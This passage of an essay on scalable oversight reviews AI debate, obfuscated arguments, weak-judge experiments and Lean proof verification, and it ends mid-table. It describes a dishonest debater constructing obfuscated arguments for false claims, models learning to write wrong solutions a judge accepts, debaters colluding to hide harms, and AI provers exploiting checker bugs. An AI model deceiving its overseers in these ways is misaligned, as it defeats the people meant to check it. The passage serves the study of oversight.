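Even if the judge could settle any claim the debate might end on, the debater challenging an argument would have to know which claim to steer the debate toward. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with people, who argued about physics problems before judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, in which both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong but neither could find the error.

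In a hypothetical argument with 100 steps, exactly one step is false. Bob is certain that the conclusion is wrong but doesn't know which step is false, so he can honestly say only that each step is 99% likely to be right. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. Checking ten steps raises the chance to 10%, and the judge would have to check 50 to have an even chance.

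The judge also has to consider the opposite case, in which all 100 steps are sound and Bob is lying when he claims there is a flaw. Bob would say the same thing in both cases. If the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely and finds that a randomly chosen step is sound, the probability that the whole argument is sound rises from 50% to only 50.25%. Finding ten sound steps raises it to about 53%.

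Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct such arguments. To defend a false claim *F*, Alice picks a statement *A* that seems about 50% likely to be true, then asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Because *F* is false, the second assertion is false if *A* is true, and the first is false otherwise. Bob can't tell which is false unless he knows whether *A* is true. Alice can split each assertion again in much the same way, doubling the number of claims each time while only one remains false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and each has a better than 99% chance of being true. In a real debate the statements also have to sound relevant, but Barnes and Christiano could apparently do this for every physics problem they studied.

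Unfamiliar concepts make a debate harder to judge. An expert can reach an answer in a few steps using concepts they may trust because of long experience, not because of any argument from simpler principles. To convince a layperson, the expert has to replace each concept with a long chain of simpler claims. Because the expert never reasoned through that chain, their expertise may not help them find an error in it. Similarly, an AI that immediately recognizes a conclusion as false using its own concepts could be as unable as the judge to find the error when its opponent argues in human ones. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that an argument can be short in terms an AI can judge but impossibly long in terms a person can judge.

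Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the debaters' computing power is limited, people can trust only arguments that the debaters could check with the resources they have, which falls far short of PSPACE. The honest debater could object that long arguments of this type often go wrong, but the judge may have no way to tell whether the objection is true.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

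Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this problem by changing who has to find the error. In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims as before, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, the human judge's verdict replaces Bob's estimates. Alice gains or loses in proportion to Bob's error, depending on whether she got its direction right.

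In the 100-step argument, Bob says 99% for every step. If Alice picks one and says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 if that step is true and loses 0.99 if it is the false one. On average she gets

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

so she can't profit from a flaw that she is unable to locate either.

Bob could try to cheat by doubting everything, including good arguments. To discourage this, the rules also reward Alice for spotting inconsistent estimates. For example, she can earn this reward if Bob gives a conclusion a 20% chance but then gives high probabilities to subclaims that would make it nearly certain. The stakes rise each round, so what Alice gains by catching Bob late outweighs what she lost earlier.

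Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice from gaining on average without needing vastly more computing power than she has. Their bound on the computing power he needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, so the guarantee is practical only if Alice splits claims into a few pieces at a time.

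An honest Alice can also win, but only if she can answer every subclaim that might come up and her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable with parameter *ρ* if, when each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of turning out differently, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρ* · *ε* of changing. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition after an error was found in the main proof.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with studies of a drug. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies found that it works. At least 10 of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If 10 picked at random were wrong, the majority would certainly be gone, but each of the 40 would have only a one in four chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, one wrong step is enough to remove support for the conclusion. If that step is equally likely to be any of the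 100, each has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion certainly loses its support, so *ρ* is 100.

The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as *ρ* raised to the number of rounds. Over three rounds, that is 64 for the drug studies and a million for the proof. The method deals with obfuscated arguments by rejecting any argument that isn't stable enough, without finding the flaw, so a correct argument that isn't stable enough will also lose.

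### Would unfamiliar reasoning be stable?

An argument's stability depends on how its subclaims support the conclusion, so an argument can be stable even if nobody understands the terms it uses. For example, an AI might judge a bridge from 60 separate measurements, each interpreted in the AI's own terms, and the verdict could stay the same despite several mistakes.

Translating an argument for the judge can make it fragile. A mathematician might rely on a single theorem that experts have tested in many ways. A judge who doesn't know the theorem needs a proof of it, and every step of that proof has to be correct. Mathematical proofs may well be unstable in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a proof assistant check mathematical subclaims, so that debate is needed only for the rest.

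The bridge inspector faces a different difficulty. If the AI learned to recognise slack joints from thousands of examples, it may be right about a joint but unable to answer the simpler subclaims that a judge would need. The theorem doesn't cover such cases, because it requires an honest Alice to be able to answer every subclaim. It also assumes that the human judge can settle the last claim. Prover-estimator debate helps with arguments too long to search, but it doesn't make a word like "slack" any less of an obstacle.

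### What the judges lacked in experiments

In 2018, AI systems were worse than people at most tasks, so researchers could not easily test a judge who was less able than the debaters. Irving and colleagues instead hid information from the judge, which they described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Their judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing those pixels.

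Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters had read a science-fiction story, and the judges, who were either people or language models, had to answer questions about it without seeing it. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Judges answered more accurately with debate than with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong and the judge asks it questions. With consultancy, people got 78% of the answers right and models got 54%.

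In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) withheld no information. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The debates and related experiments involved 507 people.

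| Study | Judge | What the judge lacked | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Image classifier | Most of the image | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | The story | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | The story | 48% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Knowledge of the topic | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Some of the debaters' ability | 84.8% | 90.4% |
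| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Some of the debaters' ability | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The biggest gains came from experiments that hid information from the judges. Khan's judges would have understood the story if they had been allowed to read it, and the debaters mainly had to show them the right passages.

The gain for people in the 2026 study is encouraging, but more than half of it only brought the group up to 50%, the level expected from random guessing. Consultancy didn't help people. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B clearly got worse, dropping from 72.3% to 47.5%.

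Other studies have tested judges less able than the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic, images and texts hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. But according to Carro and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

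*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that a critic helps a weaker judge when the critic is better at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the study, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, another criticised it, and a weaker judge that could see everything decided whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, and both conditions held in those three. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage over the judge, and the judge tended to treat its objections as testimony rather than check them.

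That finding matters for unfamiliar concepts. If a critic objects that a program fails on the input 17, the judge can work through the program with that input, but if the critic objects that a joint is slack, the judge can do little except decide whether to believe it.

None of these studies isolates a gap in concepts, where the judge has all the information and still can't understand the claim. Carro and colleagues' topics come closest, but most of the disputed statements were in ordinary language, such as one about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. A more direct test would have people with no training in category theory judge debates about functors, some of which end in a false inference. Researchers could then measure how often the judges notice a shift in the meaning of "unique", with and without an opponent who points it out.

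### Stronger debaters and persuadable judges

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the gap in general ability widens. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it. They fitted the results with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about 91% of the available points. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability if people could use models of intermediate strength as overseers.

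| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. Debate does best by a wide margin, but its 51.7% is not very reassuring, because a judge who picked one of two sides at random would be right half the time. It is more encouraging that stronger models were better judges but hardly any better at misleading judges. The models argued about general-knowledge questions, so these results provide little evidence about debates in terms unfamiliar to the judge.

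If an AI trains against a judge, it may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model's approval as the reward. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the judge also saw a critic's objections, it stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the true answers.

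This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit also prevents useful explanations. This is a drawback if the judge has to learn a new concept to understand the objection. The judge decided only whether the final answer was right, so the training rewarded correct answers rather than sound arguments.

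People can be manipulated too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as extra length, logical fallacies or needless jargon. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical trick may be weaker. Jargon alone moved verdicts by about 7 points, but too few people saw it to rule out chance. If the jargon effect is real, it is worrying because a judge who lacks a concept can't easily tell a necessary technical term from an empty one.

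Truth may also lose its advantage when judges know little. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied people talking to one AI, not watching a debate. The AI was about equally persuasive for true and false claims when people had little confidence in their own view. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth.

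*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AIs cooperate instead of competing, working together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. This should give them less incentive to manipulate the judge, but the method still requires a point that the judge can verify.

### Judging what a plan would do

Like a monitor, a judge may be able to assess an AI's aim without following its method. Suppose Alice proposes a new way to run a power grid, based on mathematics that nobody else understands. Bob says the plan would cut off a hospital's power for six hours on the coldest day of the year. The judge can understand this objection without understanding the mathematics, and the debate can narrow to a question about one switch.

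When a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, Barnes and Christiano want a method that gets the model to reveal those consequences. This is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Bob has to understand Alice's mathematics well enough to see what would happen to the hospital, so the obvious choice for Bob is a copy of Alice's model. Kenton and colleagues had one model play both parts in training. But a copy may share Alice's aims as well as her concepts. The rules reward Bob for exposing her, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. If Alice and Bob both wanted the plan to go ahead, neither would tell the judge about the hospital.

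## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee to someone who cannot follow it?

A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, is software in which people and AIs write proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, unlike debate, which can't help a judge if both AIs want the judge to be deceived. Someone who can't follow the argument can still learn that it is valid. But they have to know what it proves, and no program can check whether that is what they meant to ask.

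### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a very small proof in Lean:

```
theorem double_even (n : ℕ) : ∃ k : ℕ, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, (two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The top line is the statement. It means that for every natural number *n* there is a natural number *k* such that *n* + *n* = 2*k*. The line below it is the proof, which offers *n* itself as the value of *k* and cites an existing theorem, `two_mul`, that 2 × *n* equals *n* + *n*. (The ending `.symm` swaps the two sides of that equation.)

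Lean expands the proof to include every step. A small program called the *kernel* then checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. If the kernel works properly, it will reject any step that doesn't follow, even if there are mistakes in the AI's work or in the rest of Lean, which helps people write proofs.

Proofs also need starting points, called axioms. Of Lean's three standard axioms, one is the axiom of choice, which lets a proof pick a member of any collection that isn't empty, and the other two concern when things count as equal. Anyone can add more, so an AI could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. This is easy to catch because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. Rute (2025) said in the Lean community's chat forum that an extra axiom might sometimes be reasonable, but warned that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust".

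Most proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library that human experts review. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib, from more than 700 contributors. The definitions matter most to someone who can't follow a proof, because they determine what the proved statement means.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

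Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In essence it is:

```
∀ (a b c n : ℕ), 2 < n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers ℕ include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as properly written, since a false statement can be properly written. The version that Claude proved in September 2026 also requires *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than 0 (quoted in Asher, 2026, *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*).

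Buzzard's mistake would do little harm, because it makes the statement false, and the kernel should reject any proof of a false statement. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose someone tried to repair the theorem and accidentally required *a*, *b* and *c* to be less than 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the statement would be true only because it covers no cases, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof.

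*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found contradictory conditions of this kind in the problem sets that researchers use to test AI provers. It also found problems whose meaning had changed unnoticed because of how Lean subtracts natural numbers. The result must also be a natural number, which can't be negative, so Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0.

Careful readers miss such things too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translates the statements of 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean. Researchers reviewed the translations by hand, but AI auditors then found mistakes in 11 of them. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which it was false. By October 2026, another collection, FormalConjectures, had 3,604 statements and had merged 511 corrections of this type.

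The AI auditors caught errors that people had missed, but that doesn't make them sufficient on their own. *M2F* (2026) treats human review as the only real check on whether a statement matches its source, because an AI reviewer can miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the statement. But in *Beyond Compilation* (2026), most of the human reviewers accepted at least three statements that didn't match the textbook. An overseer probably does best with both kinds of review, since people and AIs seem to miss different things.

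### Four questions about the Riemann proof

Buzzard published four questions to ask before believing that an AI-written Lean proof proves a theorem. Eight days later, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities worked through the same questions before declaring full confidence in it.

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it?
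2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

The match was unusually easy to establish because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write the statement, so neither could have worded it to suit the proof.

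Code compiles if Lean can process all of it without errors, which can take a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for anything until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, Sutherland (2026), a mathematician at MIT, records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the whole archive compiled without errors on the day of the release. Dozens of other people soon compiled it too and got identical output.

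Code that compiles might still prove something other than the intended theorem. A file could define its own zeta function that is never zero, then prove a theorem with an impressive name about it. A program called Comparator guards against this. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, someone writes a trusted "challenge" file with the statement but no proof, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator then tests whether the submitted code proves exactly that statement from those axioms. Comparator and a separately written tool both confirmed that Alpöge's code proves Mathlib's statement, and Sutherland found that it uses only the three standard axioms. He also found that the 8,322 Mathlib files the proof relied on were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies.

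Volunteers checked the proof with several kernels to guard against a bug in any one of them. Lean's own kernel accepted every module. Lean4lean did too, after Sutherland raised its default step limit, which five modules had exceeded. Two more kernels, nanoda and con-leche, checked the whole proof as an exported 62-gigabyte file, which contains only logical steps and can't run hidden code. Nanoda took 28 minutes and con-leche took just over three.

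Some checks were inconclusive or unfinished. The versions of con-leche and con-ron, a related checker, that came with Lean at the time neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one construction in it. A newer version of con-leche did support it. Lean's own kernel checks the export slowly, on a single processor thread, and Maier reports that it was still running on the morning of 22 November, the day after the communities announced their verdict. No checker had rejected the proof. Maier also relays Sutherland's estimate that the chance of anything being "fishy" was "approximately zero".

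### Reading the Riemann statement clause by clause

The proof is 17 million lines long, but a person who wants to know what it proves has to read only about 20. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines them by removing one clause at a time to show what each clause rules out.

Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis excludes the negative even numbers (−2, −4, −6 and so on) and the number 1. Any other complex number *s* where the zeta function equals zero must have real part ½.

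Without the clause about even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) is 0 and −2 is not on Riemann's line.

The clause about 1 concerns a point where the zeta function has no value, because its sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. But every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's zeta function has a meaningless one at 1, about −0.977, which comes from Lean's convention that 1/0 is 0. When the mathematician David Loeffler first announced a Lean statement of the hypothesis, it lacked this clause, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the meaningless value had happened to be 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero in the wrong place, and Lean's "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false just because of Lean's convention. Since the value isn't 0, the versions with and without the clause are equivalent, and this can be proved in Lean.

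The release also contains its own statements about the relatives of the zeta function, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. Here one symbol does a lot of work. Two of these statements cover only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0, and if someone changed "greater than" to "at least", both would be false. One of the relatives, for example, is

(1 − 2⁻ˢ) · ζ(*s*)

The factor in brackets is zero at a column of points with real part 0, spaced about 9.06 apart. These are genuine zeros, but mathematicians don't count them when stating the hypothesis. A reader who has never seen an *L*-function could easily miss the difference between < and ≤.

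Even someone who understands all 20 lines has to trust that the name `riemannZeta` stands for the Riemann zeta function. They don't have to read how Mathlib constructs it, because Mathlib contains proofs that the function equals Riemann's sum wherever the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Away from 1, only one function has both properties. So a reader can check a definition by its consequences, which are often far more familiar than the definition.

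The definitions that the statements rely on can also change while the text stays the same. The shorter edition of the proof that Luke Sernau released five days later has the same file of statements, byte for byte, but uses a newer version of Mathlib. Some lower-level definitions differ between the two, and Sutherland notes that nobody has formally checked that they are equivalent. There is no particular reason to expect a problem, since Mathlib often changes without altering what its theorems mean.

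### When the statement is too long to read

Other theorems need far more than 20 lines. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built, and the classification lists them all. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), they are the cyclic groups of prime size, the alternating groups, sixteen more infinite families, and 26 exceptions known as sporadic groups. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

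The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's AI agents wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean, and the work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record that had to be resolved. This is a good argument for machine checking, but stating the theorem in Lean requires defining everything on the list, and Mathlib lacked most of the sporadic groups. Buzzard estimates that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

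Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This is less circular than it sounds, because the Monster is a finite simple group and any correct list of such groups must include it. If the definitions had described the Monster wrongly and left the real one out, the theorem would have been false, and no proof could have passed the check.

That reasoning catches missing groups but not surplus ones. If an entry on the list were too broad, the theorem would still be true, just weaker than people think. In the extreme case, a list that ended with "or any other finite simple group" would make the theorem trivial, and a proof of it would provide no evidence that the list was right.

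People can test for this by proving known facts about the definitions. For instance, the smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, should have exactly 7,920 elements. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) builds 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, with proofs of their sizes and simplicity. If someone proved that Axiom's definitions describe the same 15 groups, readers would have much less to take on trust.

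Sometimes the obstacle is that nobody has looked at what the code proves, rather than length. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard finds that about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases proved the main theorem, but a hurried reader might see code published with a paper and assume that it certifies the paper.

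More careful authors make the same mistake. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind the site's own web pages. All six kernels accepted every file, but 13 sentences on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

### A checked theorem beside an unchecked explanation

When an AI supplies both a Lean proof and an explanation in English, Lean checks only the proof, though people tend to assume that both have been verified. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true claim, that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and a wrong proof that factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The factorization is wrong because at *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When asked to turn the argument into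 Lean, the model used the correct factors instead and returned a valid proof, so the theorem passed even though the written argument was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result too. In one step, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the nearest Lean theorem needs five. The Lean version is therefore weaker, and it comes from a somewhat different calculation. They conclude that the Lean code doesn't show the paper to be right, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the papers in OpenAI's October release also differ from their accompanying code.

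Lean certifies a result and the formal argument for it. An English summary is a separate argument for the same result, so an overseer has to check it separately. As Torres points out, the Riemann release avoided this problem by having no written proof. Anyone who now learns the proof from a guide is relying on the guide for everything except the conclusion, which Lean has certified.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because prose is ambiguous. That result is about all possible texts, so people can still translate a particular text correctly, as they did with the 20 lines.

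### Can people trust the checker?

A kernel can have bugs, like any other program. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Nobody had proved or refuted it. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's proof, but the proof was invalid because it depended on a bug.

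Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan showed that the bug let the kernel accept a plain contradiction. No kernel bug is worse, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Lean's creator describes the episode in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), published on 1 August. The bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

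The disproof had also passed nanoda, which is supposed to catch such things because a different person wrote it in a different programming language. But it passed only an outdated version with an unrelated bug, which had been fixed a week earlier. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had let through. He compares storing huge proofs for a second check to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't start either. De Moura's partial answer is that an AI specialised in security, run with help from OpenAI, found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught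 all of them. This shows that a second checker would have stopped proofs that relied on those mistakes, but not that anyone had ever submitted such a proof.

Lean's kernel had worked well for ordinary users for years before this, but, as with KataGo, that record was weak evidence of how it would withstand a determined search for weaknesses. This is a particular worry with AI provers, because an AI rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove the theorem. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in Lean's manual, The Lean Language Reference, classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and recommends the strictest checks for them.

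So far, the worry that AI agents will exploit bugs in proof checkers seems hypothetical. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He has seen only publicity stunts that made agents look sneaky. He is well placed to hear of such cases, but a successful exploit would look like an ordinary proof until somebody found the bug. Formal proofs have an advantage here over most other AI output, because anyone can run an old proof through a better checker years later, and the exploit will then fail.

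Breitner responded by building a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its own reliability. Claude wrote both under his close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts can be interpreted as true statements about mathematical sets. A contradiction can't be interpreted that way, so con-leche can never accept one. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

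The proof about con-leche still assumes that set theory is consistent, which can't be proved without assuming something at least as strong. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program might also contain bugs. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into another programming language, with a proof that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. The same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both versions.

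It is also a little uncomfortable that Claude wrote the Riemann proof, the checker (con-leche) and the proof that the checker works, and that Lean's ordinary kernel checked the last of these. This would be a serious objection if people accepted the Riemann hypothesis only because of con-leche, but Chris Bailey's nanoda and Mario Carneiro's lean4lean also accepted the proof. A hidden flaw would have to go undetected by all these checkers and the official kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test that runs each checker on valid proofs it should accept and invalid ones it should reject, now includes 36 Lean checkers.

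In 1998 Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal balls, with the help of very long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees were about 99% certain of the proof but could not check everything. Hales then led a project to write the proof formally, which took about 20 years' worth of human labour and half a million lines. He writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability". In discussing Lean's foundations, he cites Benjamin Werner, who showed in 1997 that a close relative of Lean's logic and ordinary set theory can each be translated into the other, given some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in one would therefore produce a contradiction in the other, and mathematicians have relied on set theory for about a century without finding one.

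A machine-checked proof does not give a reader the conviction that comes from working through an argument. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). That seems fair, but this authority is unusual because anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the Riemann proof and rerun the check, and a sceptic who distrusts every existing checker can write another.

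### What a person still has to read

A careful reader has to read all of a conventional proof, but with a formal proof only needs to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it relies on. The reader also has to trust the axioms and at least one working checker, but those are the same for every theorem, so experts can examine them once for everyone.

| Theorem | Lean code in the AI's proof | What a person must read to know what it states |
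|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | One sentence of school arithmetic |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines | About 20 lines, and the Mathlib definitions they use |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43 million lines | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | Statement only | Over 10,000 lines of definitions |

The length of a proof has little to do with how much someone must read to understand what it proves. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed millions of lines, but anyone who knows what a power is can read the statement. Even the statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, is hard to read, because Mathlib doesn't yet contain the concepts it uses. An expert reading one line a minute would need four working weeks to get through the definitions, and most people couldn't understand them at all.

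Reading the statement also becomes more important when an AI writes it. The kernel checks whether a proof is valid regardless of the AI's motives, but those motives can still affect what the AI chooses to prove and how it defines the terms. De Moura reports that people are already proposing Lean libraries of more than a billion lines. Nobody will review those the way experts have reviewed Mathlib, and theorems in them will rest on definitions that no person has read.

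Readers could check the definition of the zeta function without following it because they already knew which facts should hold of the function. Similarly, they could check a definition of the group M₁₁ against the known fact that it has 7,920 elements. If an AI invents a concept and proves a theorem about it, people have no such facts to test the definition against, so they may learn very little from even a valid proof.

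## Can formal verification replace understanding outside mathematics?

The people who checked the Riemann proof had a statement that experts had already agreed on. Nobody has written a comparable statement of what makes a hospital safe or a chatbot harmless. Outside mathematics, formal verification has been used longest in software, because people can describe a program exactly, as they can a theorem.

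### Software with proofs

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what every other program on the computer may do. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia published a proof that its 8,700 or so lines of C code do exactly what its specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years and produced some 200,000 lines of proof. It rules out whole classes of fault, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, which attackers often exploit.

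The proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the processor works as its manual describes. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read protected memory. seL4's developers had to add a workaround for those processors, although nothing was wrong with their proof.

CompCert, a compiler by the computer scientist Xavier Leroy, translates C programs into machine instructions, with a proof that the translation behaves like the original. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested 11 compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 new bugs. They spent about six years of processor time on CompCert and found no mistranslations in the part Leroy had verified, though they did find faults outside it. In one case, CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the processor leaves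 only 16 bits for that number, so it can't go below −32,768. CompCert's formal description of the processor had left out this limit. Another program, the assembler, rejected the instruction before it could run.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. They cite research on rowhammer, in which a program reads one row of memory so many times that electrical interference changes the data in the next row.

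Verified software is much more reliable than ordinary software, and its remaining faults tend to come from assumptions in the proof. This tradeoff is worthwhile for a compiler because people can list most of those assumptions.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of guarantee to AI systems that act in the world. They call the approach *guaranteed safe AI*, and it has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. Each part can be weaker or stronger:

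| Part | A weak version | The strongest version they list |
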